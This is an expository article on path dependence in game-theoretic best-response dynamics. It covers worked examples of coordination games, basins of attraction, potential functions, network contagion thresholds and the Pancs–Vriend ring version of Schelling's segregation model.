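# Path dependence in best-response dynamics: when the starting state fixes the equilibrium, and when logit noise removes the dependence

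## What are best-response dynamics, and what does it mean for the outcome to depend on the starting state?

Best-response dynamics are game theory models in which players revise their choices one at a time, each switching to the choice with the highest payoff given what everyone else is currently doing. The players are myopic, meaning that they ignore how others will react and don't plan for later rounds. Economists and computer scientists use these models to study how a population might arrive at an equilibrium without anyone working it out in advance.

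Many games have several equilibria, and the one that players reach by revising their strategies often depends on the state in which they began. This is called path dependence. Whether it occurs depends on details of the revision rule that look minor, such as what an indifferent player does, or how often a player chooses an action that gives her a lower payoff than she could get. The same game can therefore be path dependent under one revision rule and not under another.

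### Games and equilibria

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. For example, two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each keeps left or right, and each gets utility 1 if they make the same choice and 0 otherwise. A state lists every player's current action, so this game has four states, LL, LR, RL and RR, with the first driver's choice written first.

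A best response is an action that gives a player the highest utility she can get while everyone else's actions stay fixed. If the other driver keeps left, the best response is to keep left too. In the notation of Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (*Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games*, 2022), player i's best response to the others' actions a₋ᵢ is the action aᵢ that maximises uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ). A Nash equilibrium is a state in which every player is playing a best response, so nobody can gain by changing alone. In the road game, LL and RR are Nash equilibria, but LR and RL are not.

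An equilibrium is strict if any player who changes her action alone becomes worse off. LL is strict because a driver who switches sides lowers her payoff from 1 to 0. In a non-strict equilibrium, some player could change without becoming worse off. For example, if three committee members all vote for a motion that needs only two votes, the equilibrium is non-strict because any one of them could vote against it and the motion would still pass. Heinrich and colleagues consider only games without ties in payoffs, so the distinction doesn't arise. Ties are common in models of housing, and much depends on them.

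In a coordination game such as the road game, players do best by matching each other, so each shared choice is an equilibrium. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives a version with a whole population. Cars arrive on an island all at once, and the drivers have no bias toward either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the remaining drivers choose it too. From the drivers' preferences alone, we can list the two possible outcomes but can't tell which one will occur.

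### Schelling's model of segregation

Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation has far more than two equilibria. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, ran it by hand with counters on a board. The counters belong to two groups, each occupies one square, and some squares stay vacant. A counter's neighbours are the counters on the (up to) eight surrounding squares. A counter is discontented if fewer than half of its neighbours belong to its own group, and it then moves to the nearest vacant square where at least half do. When 138 counters were placed at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, 43 were discontented, and the average share of like neighbours was 53% for one group and 46% for the other. After one sequence of moves ended, those averages were about five-sixths and four-fifths, although the rule required only half.

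Read as a game, the model has households as players and locations as actions, and a state is a complete map of who lives where. Utility depends on s, the share of a household's neighbours who belong to its own group. Two utility functions matter most:

- Stair-like utility equals 1 if s reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. With the threshold at one half this is Schelling's own assumption, and Pancs and Vriend (2003), in *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited*, call it "flat".
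- Asymmetrically peaked utility equals 2s up to s = 1/2, and m + 2(1 − m)(1 − s) from there on. It is highest, at 1, in a half-and-half neighbourhood, falls to 0 with no like neighbours and to m with only like neighbours. For m between 0 and 1, a household likes a mixed neighbourhood best but would rather be in a large majority than in a small minority.

Even a small model city can have billions of states. For a board of 25 squares with ten households in each of two groups and five vacancies, Pancs and Vriend count about 4.9 billion distinct allocations, treating two maps as the same if they differ only by exchanging the groups. Under flat utility, 430,110 of these are Nash equilibria. None is strict, because in each one some household could move and be no worse off.

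The geometry varies from paper to paper. *Dynamic models of residential segregation* (Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen, 2018) uses a square grid whose opposite edges join, so no household lives at a border. Pancs and Vriend use an ordinary board, and a ring for the one-dimensional case. Schelling also had a one-dimensional version, a line without vacancies in which a mover squeezes in between two others. The ring in *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation* (2012) has no vacancies either, but a random pair of unhappy individuals from opposite groups trade places. Each trade relocates two players at once, so results from that model do not automatically carry over to models in which one household moves into an empty home.

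### Three rules for revising a choice

The process starts in some state. At each step, one randomly chosen player can change her action while everyone else's stays the same. Let d be the change in her own utility from the proposed move. Grauwin and colleagues compare three rules for the probability that she makes the move.

| Rule | Gain (d > 0) | Tie (d = 0) | Loss (d < 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict best response | 1 | 0 | 0 |
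| Non-strict best response | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Logit, with noise level T > 0 | 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), more than 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), less than 1/2 |

Under the strict best-response rule, a player moves only if the move strictly raises her utility. Pancs and Vriend call this reluctance "inertia". Under the non-strict rule, she also makes neutral moves, which leave her own utility unchanged, with probability one half. The choice of one half is a convention, since any probability strictly between zero and one would allow the same moves and change only how fast they happen.

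The logit rule also lets a player accept a loss, with a probability that shrinks as the loss grows. At T = 0.1, she turns down a gain of 0.5 less than 1% of the time and accepts a loss of 0.5 equally rarely, but she accepts a loss of 0.1 about 27% of the time. At T = 1, she accepts the loss of 0.5 about 38% of the time. As T goes to 0, the rule approaches the non-strict best-response rule, with its coin toss at ties, and at very large T every decision is close to a coin toss. Grauwin and colleagues point out that the random part can stand for things the utility function omits, such as the quality of the dwelling or the distance to work, so a move that lowers utility need not be a mistake.

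"Best response" refers to two different rules in this literature. In Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen's model, one household and one vacant home are drawn at random, and the household moves if it would gain at all, even if a much better home is vacant elsewhere. This is a better-response rule. In Pancs and Vriend's model, the household inspects every vacancy and picks at random among the best positions, including its current one if that is among the best. *A unified framework for Schelling's model of segregation* (2011) likewise describes their agent as assessing each vacant site to find the one with the highest utility. If a household has utility 0.2 and two vacancies would give it 0.6 and 1, it always moves to the one that gives 1 under Pancs and Vriend's rule, but under the better-response rule it moves to whichever is drawn first.

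The two rules come to rest in exactly the same states, because under the strict version of either, nobody moves if no vacancy offers anyone a gain, and somebody eventually moves if one does. But the routes differ, so the chance of reaching a particular resting state from a given start can differ too. With only two actions, as in the road game, the rules are identical, because the only alternative is also the best one. They are nearly identical under stair-like utility, where every gain is a jump from 0 to 1 and no position could be better. Schelling's rule, which moves a counter to the nearest satisfactory square, is therefore a best response with distance as the tie-breaker. The distinction matters most under peaked utility, where a household offered a slight improvement may take it and pass up a much larger one.

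### When the long run can depend on the start

Under all three rules, the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state, not on how the population reached it, so the process is a Markov chain. A recurrent class is a set of states that the process cannot leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. If a recurrent class has only one state, that state is called absorbing, because the process never leaves it. States outside every recurrent class are transient, which means the process eventually leaves them for good.

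Under the strict best-response rule, the road game has both absorbing and transient states. LL and RR are absorbing because neither driver can gain by switching. In LR, if the first driver is randomly chosen to revise, she switches to right and the state becomes RR; if the second is chosen, he switches to left and the state becomes LL. Play never returns to LR, so LR is transient, and so is RL.

A recurrent class can contain more than one state. In matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, one player always has a reason to turn their coin over. Play therefore cycles through all four states forever, and these states form a single recurrent class with no resting state.

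If a game has finitely many states and only one recurrent class, the process eventually enters that class from any starting state, because a finite chain cannot stay in transient states forever. The long-run share of time it spends in each state is then the same wherever it started. Path dependence in the long run therefore requires at least two recurrent classes. If there are two, a process that starts in one can never enter the other, as an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on Markov chains illustrates with a small diagram. A process that starts in a transient state may be able to reach several classes, in which case the starting state determines only the probability of ending in each. From LR, for example, the process is equally likely to end in LL or RR.

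Under the strict best-response rule, every Nash equilibrium is absorbing, whether or not it is strict, because no player can gain by switching strategy. So any game with two or more equilibria has two or more recurrent classes. Under the non-strict rule, only strict equilibria are sure to be absorbing, and under the logit rule no state is absorbing, because every possible move has a positive probability.

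Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, makes a similar point through what he calls the Ergodic Theorem. If a process has finitely many states, if the probabilities of moving between them do not change over time, and if it can get from any state to any other, then it has a unique long-run distribution over outcomes. Anyone who holds that history matters in the long run must say which of these conditions fails. In a game with a fixed number of players, fixed payoffs and a fixed rule, the first two hold, so what remains is that some states are out of reach from others. (Page's last condition asks for slightly more than necessary. Transient states do no harm as long as there is a single recurrent class.)

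Page also distinguishes between the past affecting the next outcome and the past affecting long-run outcomes, and he calls the second equilibrium dependence. According to Page, eligible men in early Stuart England took turns in elected office, so who held a seat next depended on who had held it before, but over the long run each man held it about equally often. Almost every revision process has the short-run kind of dependence, because players respond to the current state.

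### Starting state, order of moves and early chance events

When more than one long-run outcome is possible, the order of moves can matter as well as the starting state. In the road game, starting in LL and starting in RR lead to different equilibria whatever the order of moves. From LR, the equilibrium reached depends only on the order of moves.

Schelling found the same thing on his board. From the same initial placement, he reached one equilibrium by moving the discontented counters roughly from the upper left corner downward, and another by moving them from the centre outward. The second was also segregated but more broken up. He concluded that the particular outcome depends very much on the order of moves, and "the character of the outcome not very much". Two cities may therefore both be segregated but have their boundaries in quite different places.

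The order in which players move can also determine whether play reaches an equilibrium at all. Heinrich and colleagues construct a three-player game with two actions per player and a single equilibrium. If the players take turns in a fixed order from a certain starting state, they cycle through four other states forever, but if the next player is chosen at random, they eventually reach the equilibrium. In games with more than two players and randomly drawn payoffs, the fraction in which a fixed order leads to an equilibrium goes to 0 as the games grow, while a random order leads to one in almost every large game that has one. Such cycles cannot occur in potential games, where a single function of the state rises with every improving move, so any order that keeps giving each player a turn ends at an equilibrium. The order can still determine which equilibrium play reaches, as in the road game,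 which is a potential game.

Early chance events can affect the outcome even when every run begins identically and nobody ever revises a choice. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, let two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters. In the model as Arthur had set it up in 1983, two types of agent arrive in random order and each adopts one technology for good. One type naturally prefers A and the other B, but each technology is worth more to an agent the more people have already adopted it. While the numbers are close, each agent follows her own taste, so A's lead rises or falls by one with equal probability. Once the lead is large enough, the agents who naturally prefer B also choose A, and every later agent adopts A. B can win in the same way. Every run starts from an empty market, so the difference in outcome comes from who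 happens to arrive early. If A needed a lead of 10 to lock in and B a lead of 30, A would win three times in four.

All of these are called path dependence somewhere in the literature. Page reserves the term for processes in which the order of past outcomes matters, and coins "phat dependence" for those in which the set of past outcomes matters but not their order. In his terms, a population whose final equilibrium varies with its starting state follows a state-dependent process with equilibrium dependence.

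Pancs and Vriend note that their model has three sources of randomness even without noise in the decisions: the initial allocation, the order of moves and the way households break ties. When two simulation runs end differently, any of the three could be the cause. To isolate the effect of the starting state, Grauwin and colleagues began their simulations from either a random city or a completely segregated one. For the two best-response rules, they ran each setting 200 times to average out the effects of move order and tie-breaking, then compared the mean results from the two starts.

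## Why can strict best response lock a population into the equilibrium nearest its start?

Suppose ten players each choose one action, A or B, and play it against all nine others. Two players earn 3 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. All-A and all-B are both strict equilibria, even though everyone earns more at all-A. A player who switches alone falls from 27 to 0 at all-A and from 18 to 0 at all-B.

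If x of the other nine play A, a player earns 3x from A and 2(9 − x) from B. A earns more when x > 3.6, so A is the best response when at least four of the others play it. Ties never arise because x is a whole number, so the strict and non-strict rules are the same in this game.

Let k be the number of A-players among all ten. An A-player sees only k − 1 others playing A, since she doesn't play against herself, while a B-player sees all k. If players revise one at a time, the result depends on k as follows:

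- From k = 5 or more, every A-player sees at least four others playing A and stays. Every B-player wants to switch, so everyone ends at A.
- From k = 3 or fewer, every B-player sees at most three A-players and stays. Every A-player wants to switch, so everyone ends at B.
- At k = 4, all ten players want to switch. An A-player earns 9 and would earn 12 from B, while a B-player earns 10 and would earn 12 from A. If an A-player moves first, k falls to 3 and play goes to all-B. If a B-player moves first, k rises to 5 and play goes to all-A. With a random first mover, all-A has a 60% chance, because six of the ten are B-players.

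Under best response, a population that reaches all-B stays there. At least four players would have to choose A at a loss before anyone else wanted to follow. Steps of this kind are counted in models where players make mistakes.

Distance only roughly predicts which equilibrium a population reaches. A population with five A-players is five switches from each equilibrium but always reaches all-A. With four A-players, it is closer to all-B but still reaches all-A more often than all-B.

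### Thresholds, basins and risk dominance

The same reasoning works for any number of players N and any payoffs that make both all-A and all-B strict equilibria. Write u(A,B) for the payoff from playing A against B, and so on. A is the best response when the share of others playing A is above

q = [u(B,B) − u(A,B)] / ([u(B,B) − u(A,B)] + [u(A,A) − u(B,A)]).

Morris (2000) uses this formula in *Contagion* to reduce the payoffs to a single number, q. The numerator is what a player loses by playing A against a B-player, and the denominator is that loss plus what she loses by playing B against an A-player. In the ten-player game, q is 2/(2 + 3) = 2/5.

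Let t be the smallest whole number above q(N − 1). In the example, t is 4. Play ends at all-A if it starts with t + 1 or more A-players, and at all-B if it starts with t − 1 or fewer. If it starts with exactly t, the first player to move decides the outcome. If q(N − 1) is a whole number, however, some players can be indifferent. With eleven players, for instance, a B-player who sees four A-players among the other ten earns 12 from either action. Under the strict rule an indifferent player does not switch, so four A-players always lead to all-B and five always lead to all-A.

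The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states from which play is sure to end there. Of the ten-player game's 1,024 states, 638 lie in the basin of all-A, 176 lie in the basin of all-B, and the 210 with exactly four A-players lie in neither. If each player chose her opening action by coin toss, the population would reach all-A about 75% of the time.

In a two-action game of this kind, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin. The term comes from the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. All-A is risk dominant when q is below 1/2, meaning A is the best response for a player who thinks her partner is equally likely to choose either action.

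The risk-dominant equilibrium need not be the one with the highest payoff. In a stag hunt, hunting yields 4 if the partner also hunts and 0 otherwise, while gathering yields 3 whatever the partner does. If A is hunting, then q = 3/4. With ten players, hunting is the best response only if at least seven of the other nine hunt. A population that starts with six hunters ends with everyone gathering, and each player gets 27 instead of the 36 they would get if all hunted. From a coin-toss start, the ten players reach the all-hunting equilibrium only about 9% of the time.

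### Why play comes to rest

In the ten-player game the two members of a pair always earn the same amount. Add up what each of the 45 pairs earns, counting one member's payoff per pair, and call the total Φ. When one player switches, only her own nine pairs change, and Φ changes by exactly as much as her own utility does. A function with this property at every single move is a potential function. With k A-players,

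Φ(k) = 3k(k − 1)/2 + (10 − k)(9 − k).

| A-players (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential Φ | 90 | 72 | 59 | 51 | 48 | 50 | 57 | 69 | 86 | 108 | 135 |

Every move under strict best response raises Φ. There are finitely many states, so Φ cannot rise forever, and play stops at a state where no single switch would raise it. Such a state is an equilibrium, because a switch raises the mover's utility only if it raises Φ.

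In the table, Φ is lowest at k = 4 and rises in both directions, so play moves toward the equilibrium on the side where it started. All-A has a higher potential than all-B, but for a population to reach it from all-B, Φ would first have to fall from 90 to 48, and under strict best response nobody makes a move that lowers Φ.

A state with higher potential can have lower total payoffs. In the stag hunt, each pair contributes 1 to the potential if both hunt, 3 if both gather and 0 if they differ. The potential is therefore 45 when all ten hunt and 135 when all ten gather, although everyone earns more when all ten hunt.

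When a potential game has many equilibria, the starting state determines which one play reaches. Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues (2024), in *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games*, studied two players with K actions each who take turns playing best responses. They ranked the K² states at random, and each player prefers the higher-ranked of any two states she can choose between. When K is large, the game has about K/2 equilibria, and play reaches one of them within 2K moves. On average, the best-ranked equilibria attract about 2.7K starting states each, and the worst-ranked about K.

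Better equilibria therefore have larger basins, but the advantage is small. When each player has 100 actions, there are about 50 equilibria. From a random start, the players reach roughly the 22nd best on average, compared with about the 25th if an equilibrium were picked at random.

### When everyone revises at once

The potential-function argument requires players to move one at a time. Each player calculates her gain as if the others stay put, so when several move together, Φ can stay level or fall even though every mover expected to gain.

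Simultaneous revision does little harm in the original ten-player game. If all ten players revise at once from k = 4, the four A-players switch to B and the six B-players switch to A, which gives k = 6. In the next round, the four B-players switch to A. The outcome therefore no longer depends on who moves first, and every state with four A-players is in the basin of all-A.

Now let a pair earn 2 each for matching on either action, so that q is 1/2, and start with five A-players and five B-players. Each player sees four others who share her action and five who don't, so she earns 8 and expects 10 from switching. All ten switch, the population is again split five and five, and everyone still earns 8. The same thing happens in every later round, so play never settles. Morris gives a similar example in which A-players and B-players alternate along a line. Everyone copies the neighbours, so everyone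 changes action in every round.

Cycles of this kind require perfectly synchronised moves. If each player revises in a given round only with some probability below one, eventually just one of the ten will switch. The split is then six to four, and the larger group's action takes over. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, use this kind of revision rule because it eventually reaches an equilibrium in every game where, from each state, some sequence of best responses leads to an equilibrium.

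### Games without a potential function

Most games have no potential function, and in these games best responses can cycle even if players move one at a time. Researchers study how common cycling is by drawing payoffs at random and examining how best response behaves in a typical game.

When two players take turns and there are no ties, every action has a single best reply, so the starting state and the choice of who moves first fix the whole path. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, counted the equilibria and loops where such paths can end. If the two players' payoffs are independent and each has n actions, the expected number of equilibria is one. The expected number of closed loops (including equilibria) grows like half the natural logarithm of n, and the longest loop has length on the order of √n. The starting state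 then determines which loop the players fall into. If the players always receive identical payoffs, the only loops are the equilibria, of which there are about n/2.

In large two-player games with independent payoffs, best-response play from most starting states ends in a loop. Heinrich and colleagues found that the probability of reaching an equilibrium is approximately √(π/n) when each player has n actions, or about 18% with 100 actions each. The order of moves does not affect this probability, because a player who moves twice in a row repeats her best response.

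Small changes to the game or to the rule remove the problem. *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini, 2022) studies games in which the two players' payoffs coincide in each state with probability p and are otherwise independent. For any p above zero, the probability that best response reaches an equilibrium approaches 1 as the number of actions grows. Karelas and colleagues also cite a proof by Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza that better response, under which a player may take any improvement, nearly always finds an equilibrium, if one exists, in large games with independent payoffs.

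With three or more players, the order of moves becomes decisive, as the earlier three-player example showed. Heinrich and colleagues simulated three-player games in which the order repeats after a partly random stretch. Play reached an equilibrium more often when that stretch was longer, but the runs that reached one also took longer on average.

Their evidence that a random order nearly always succeeds was partly simulation and partly a proof for games with two actions per player, taken from *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (2019). Johnston and colleagues have since proved a stronger result. They call a game connected if it has an equilibrium and best responses can lead from every non-equilibrium state to every equilibrium. Among games without ties that have an equilibrium, the share that are not connected shrinks exponentially with the number of players,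 provided that each player has few actions relative to the number of players.

In a connected game, play can reach any equilibrium from any starting state that isn't itself an equilibrium. The starting state affects only the probability of reaching each one, and the order of moves determines which one play reaches. In the ten-player game, by contrast, only the 210 states with four A-players can lead to both equilibria.

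The same group extended the result to games with many actions in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026). They found that, as the number of actions grows, about 1.3% of three-player games and about 0.002% of four-player games with an equilibrium remain unconnected. With two players, almost none are connected.

These results cover games drawn at random, so they are a poor guide to how often the starting state locks in an equilibrium in the games that economists want to study. Lock-in looks like an exception among random games, and potential games are a vanishing share of all games with many players. But a random game has no reason to resemble a coordination game, where one player's switch to A makes A more attractive to others. The proofs of connectedness also assume that nobody is ever indifferent, which excludes Schelling's model.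 Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong (2024), in *Finding pure Nash equilibria in large random games*, allow ties and prove that random-order best response still reaches an equilibrium with high probability in games with many players and two actions each.

### Who plays against whom

So far, each of the ten players in the coordination game has played all the others. If they instead sit in a ring and each plays only her two neighbours, with the same payoffs, a B-player with one A-neighbour earns 2 and would earn 3 by switching to A. One A-neighbour is therefore enough to make her switch. Two adjacent A-players never switch back, because each has the other as a neighbour, so A spreads from them around the whole ring. When everyone plays everyone, a population that starts with two A-players always ends up with all ten playing B.

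On the ring, even one A-player has a good chance of converting the whole population. She wants to switch to B, but both of her neighbours want to switch to A. If the next mover is chosen at random, a neighbour moves before she does with probability 2/3, and the resulting pair of A-players then converts everyone else.

Morris asked when a small cluster can do this in an infinite population. Each player has a finite set of neighbours and plays A if at least a share q of them do. The contagion threshold of a pattern of neighbours is the largest q for which some finite group of A-players can convert the whole population by best response alone. The ten-player payoffs, with q = 2/5, give different results on different patterns:

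| Pattern of neighbours | Neighbours per player | Contagion threshold | Can a finite cluster of A-players convert everyone at q = 2/5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, one neighbour on each side | 2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Square lattice, without diagonals | 4 | 1/4 | No |
| Square lattice, with diagonals | 8 | 3/8 | No |
| Square lattice, up to two steps in each direction | 24 | 5/12 | Yes |
| Hierarchy, one superior and two subordinates | 3 | 1/3 | No |

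On a lattice, the threshold depends on the share of A-players among the neighbours of a B-player just outside a long, straight edge of A-territory. With four neighbours, one plays A, so her payoff would be 3 from A and is 6 from B. With eight, three play A, and the payoffs are 9 and 10. With 24, ten play A, and A is better by 30 to 28, so a large enough, roughly round cluster of A-players can grow without limit. Extending the neighbourhood further raises the threshold toward 1/2.

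Morris explains what stops the spread using a group's cohesion, the smallest share of neighbours that any member has inside the group. If a group of B-players has cohesion above 1 − q, here 3/5, none of them ever switches, whatever happens outside. All the players on one side of a straight line across the lattice form a group with cohesion 3/4 when each has four neighbours, 5/8 when each has eight, and 7/12 when each has 24. Only the last is below 3/5. In general, a finite cluster fails to convert everyone if a cohesive enough group of B-players exists outside it, and Morris proves that contagion is possible when no such group can survive.

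No pattern of neighbours has a contagion threshold above 1/2. If q is above 1/2, a player switches to A only when more than half of her neighbours already play A, so each switch reduces the number of links between A-players and B-players. A finite cluster of A-players starts with finitely many of these links, so it can convert only finitely many players. Therefore, when A is risk dominant, local interaction can move a population away from all-B, but a finite group of B-players can never convert a population at all-A.

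Thresholds come close to 1/2 when neighbourhoods overlap heavily and players far from the original cluster have similar shares of their neighbours on the side facing it. The hierarchy lacks this overlap because the number of people within reach grows exponentially with the number of steps. A-players on the advancing edge therefore share few neighbours and seldom reinforce each other.

Unlike what happens to a lone A-player on the ring, these results don't depend on timing. If q is below the threshold, some finite cluster converts everyone whatever the order of moves, as long as players switch only to best responses and keep getting chances to revise. If q is above the threshold, no finite cluster converts everyone under any order. The details of the revision rule matter only when q exactly equals the threshold.

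Where contagion fails, the starting state can select among many equilibria, not just two. On the lattice with four neighbours, take a two-by-two square of A-players surrounded by B-players. Each A-player has two A-neighbours, so she earns 6 and would earn only 4 by switching to B. Each B-player next to the square has one A-neighbour and stays with B. The square therefore neither grows nor shrinks, and any arrangement of such squares, spaced far enough apart, is a separate equilibrium. Schelling's model can likewise settle into many different maps. For networks in which the number of people within a given number of steps grows more slowly than exponentially, Morris proves that equilibria with both actions exist whenever q lies between the contagion threshold and one minus that threshold.

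Scattered A-players can spread A through the population when a single cluster cannot. Suppose that each player on the infinite four-neighbour lattice independently starts at A with some small probability. By chance, the lattice will contain a very large rectangle of A-players and, elsewhere, many two-by-two squares of A-players that survive on their own. Where a square touches the rectangle's edge, the B-players beside it along that edge have two A-neighbours each and switch. The rest of the row then switches too, which enlarges the rectangle and makes it more likely to touch another square. Morris cites a result by Lee and Valentinyi suggesting that the risk-dominant action always takes over from such a start, even when q is well above the contagion threshold of 1/4.

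## When is it enough to let players make indifferent moves?

Neutral moves, which leave the mover's own utility unchanged, can let a population leave a state where the strict rule would keep it. In the committee of three, a motion needs two votes to pass, and each member gets utility 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The members reconsider their votes one at a time. The game has five equilibria: all three vote in favour, exactly two do (in three possible ways), or nobody does. The last is an equilibrium because no member can pass the motion by switching alone.

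Under the strict rule, all five are absorbing, and a committee that starts with no votes in favour never passes the motion. Under the non-strict rule, a member sometimes switches to yes because she is indifferent. The motion is then one vote short, and either of the other two members gains by voting yes. Once there are two votes, neither supporter withdraws, because that would defeat the motion, but the third member is indifferent and switches between yes and no. The four states in which the motion passes therefore form a single recurrent class, which the process reaches from every starting state.

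In this game, neutral moves join four of the five resting points into one class and lead from the fifth to a state where somebody can improve. Neither can happen at a strict equilibrium, where any change makes the mover worse off. Suppose that voting yes lowers a member's payoff by 0.1. A committee with no votes in favour is then in a strict equilibrium, because a member who switched alone would lose 0.1 and gain nothing. Each state with exactly two votes in favour is also a strict equilibrium. The process can't leave any of these four states under either rule, so the outcome again depends on the start. A much smaller reduction in payoff would have the same effect.

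Two strict equilibria are therefore enough for path dependence under the non-strict rule. A game with no strict equilibria can also be path dependent. Suppose that the two drivers on the narrow road also choose whether to switch on their headlights, and that neither cares about headlights. Every equilibrium is then non-strict, since a driver can always switch the headlights on or off without lowering their payoff. But these neutral moves never change which side the drivers use, so the left-hand and right-hand states remain two separate recurrent classes. The long run is independent of the start only if neutral and improving moves together lead from every state to the same class.

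### Complete segregation on a ring

Pancs and Vriend proved that this condition holds in a one-dimensional version of Schelling's model, where agents are arranged on a ring with no vacancies. There are m agents of each type, X and O, and an agent's neighbours are the k nearest agents on each side. When her turn comes, she leaves her place, the gap closes, and she inserts herself wherever her utility would be highest. As on their board, she breaks ties at random, so she may make neutral moves.

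Pancs and Vriend considered four utility functions. The first is Schelling's flat utility, with its threshold at one half. The other three peak when exactly half of an agent's neighbours are of her own type. One of these drops to zero as soon as the agent is in a minority, and another treats majorities and minorities alike. The last, which they call "spiked", is zero except at an even split.

If m is larger than k, the process reaches complete segregation from every starting state, with all the Xs in one block and all the Os in another. The completely segregated states form the only recurrent class. This holds for all four functions, so it holds even when everyone strictly prefers an even mix to living among their own type. Pancs and Vriend add that it would still hold if agents preferred every minority position to every majority position, as long as they liked an even mix best.

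A ring of eight agents with one neighbour on each side shows how this can happen. Suppose the ring starts as XXOOXXOO, where the last agent sits next to the first. Everyone has one neighbour of each type and nobody can do better, so nobody moves under the strict rule. Under the non-strict rule, the first X may leave and reinsert herself just before the other pair of Xs, which gives XOOXXXOO. She still has one neighbour of each type, so the move is neutral. But the X she left behind now has an O on each side. When that agent's turn comes, she gains by moving to the edge of the group of three, which leaves a ring of four Xs followed by four Os.

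Everyone had an ideal neighbourhood at the start, but now only the four agents at the borders do. Agents inside the blocks move to a border when they can, but an X who arrives there joins the end of the X block and pushes the previous end agent inward. The blocks therefore survive although their members keep changing places. Complete segregation is an equilibrium under flat utility, where only neutral moves remain, but not under the peaked and spiked functions, where somebody always wants to move.

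### Why ideal places never run out

The proof relies on the fact that whoever moves next can always find an ideal place, one with k Xs and k Os around it. If the mover is an X, taking her off the ring leaves m Os, m − 1 Xs and 2m − 1 gaps between neighbouring agents. A gap is ideal if the k nearest agents on each side include exactly k Xs in total.

Each X appears in the counts of 2k gaps, so the counts add up to 2k(m − 1). If every gap were ideal they would add up to k(2m − 1), which is k more. Some gaps must therefore have a count below k. Moving along the ring by one gap changes the count by at most one, because one agent enters the window and one leaves it. There are then two possibilities:

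- If some other gap has a count above k, the count has to pass through k on the way up and again on the way down, so at least two gaps are ideal.
- If no gap has a count above k, the total shortfall of k is spread over at most k gaps. At least 2m − 1 − k gaps are then ideal, and since m is larger than k, this is at least m.

Either way there are at least two ideal places. An agent who already has one can always find another just as good, so no equilibrium on the ring is strict. With peaked or spiked utility, everyone also has an ideal neighbourhood in every equilibrium, since anyone who didn't would move to get one.

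The rest of the proof gives a sequence of moves from any state to complete segregation. Pancs and Vriend define a "seed" as k agents of one type followed by k of the other, such as XXXXOOOO when k is 4. The gap in the middle of a seed is ideal for both types. If another X enters the gap, the seed becomes five Xs followed by four Os, and the gap between the last X and the first O is again ideal for both types. All the agents outside the seed can move into it one at a time this way, until only two blocks remain.

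If the ring has no seed, agents can build one in a few moves. Suppose an agent, say an X, has an ideal place. The other Xs in her neighbourhood move to the middle one at a time, until k + 1 Xs stand together with Os on both sides. Further moves then bring k Os together on one side of these Xs. By the counting argument, any agents who have to get out of the way have ideal places to move to.

Each of these moves takes an agent to an ideal place, so it is a best response under any of the four utility functions. The proof depends on neutral moves because some of the movers already have ideal places. These agents would stay put under the strict rule, and the sequence could stop before a seed forms. Under the non-strict rule, the whole sequence has positive probability from every state. Complete segregation is permanent once it occurs, so the process is certain to reach it eventually.

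Convergence can take a very long time. Pancs and Vriend simulated a ring with 100 agents of each type and four neighbours on each side, starting from a random arrangement with 110 clusters (unbroken runs of one type). Under flat utility, the ring segregated completely within 25,000 turns. Under peaked or spiked utility, it still had six clusters after 50 million turns, or 250,000 per agent.

The number of clusters also changed erratically. In the peaked run, it stayed at twelve for almost 100,000 turns, then jumped to 75 and later reached 100, about as many as in a random arrangement, before falling again. Such a jump begins when a cluster shrinks to exactly four agents. An agent of the other type can then enter the middle of the cluster and find an even mix there, and her arrival splits the cluster and opens more ideal places nearby. Complete segregation can't break up this way because each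 of the two blocks always contains all the agents of its type, which is more than four.

### The strict rule on the same ring

A ring with ten agents of each type, where each agent has four neighbours on each side, has 92,378 arrangements if swapping the two types doesn't count as a new one. With peaked or spiked utility, 18 of these are equilibria, and in all 18 every agent has exactly four neighbours of each type. In some the types alternate one by one, and in others in pairs or blocks of five. A ring that starts in one of these equilibria stays there under the strict rule but is certain to segregate under the non-strict rule.

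Pancs and Vriend ran each combination of rule and utility function 1,000 times from random starts, for 100,000 turns per run:

| Utility | Equilibria | Completely segregated runs, non-strict rule | Completely segregated runs, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 28 | 1,000 | 995 |
| Peaked or spiked | 18 | 1,000 | 997 |

The three exceptions under peaked or spiked utility all ended in an equilibrium with four blocks of five. Three cases are too few to estimate the rate of exceptions precisely, and it could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 per 1,000. But the long-run outcome can clearly depend on the starting state, though it hardly ever does from a random start. Only about one arrangement in 5,000 is an integrated equilibrium, and in nearly every other state somebody wants to move.

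Small changes to the model can also remove these traps. With 11 agents of each type, only the one-by-one alternating pattern still fits around the ring, so one equilibrium remains. If the groups differ in size, no equilibrium exists under peaked or spiked utility, because an even split around every agent requires equal numbers. There is also no equilibrium if the ring is cut into a line, because some agents near the ends then have an odd number of neighbours, which can't be split evenly.

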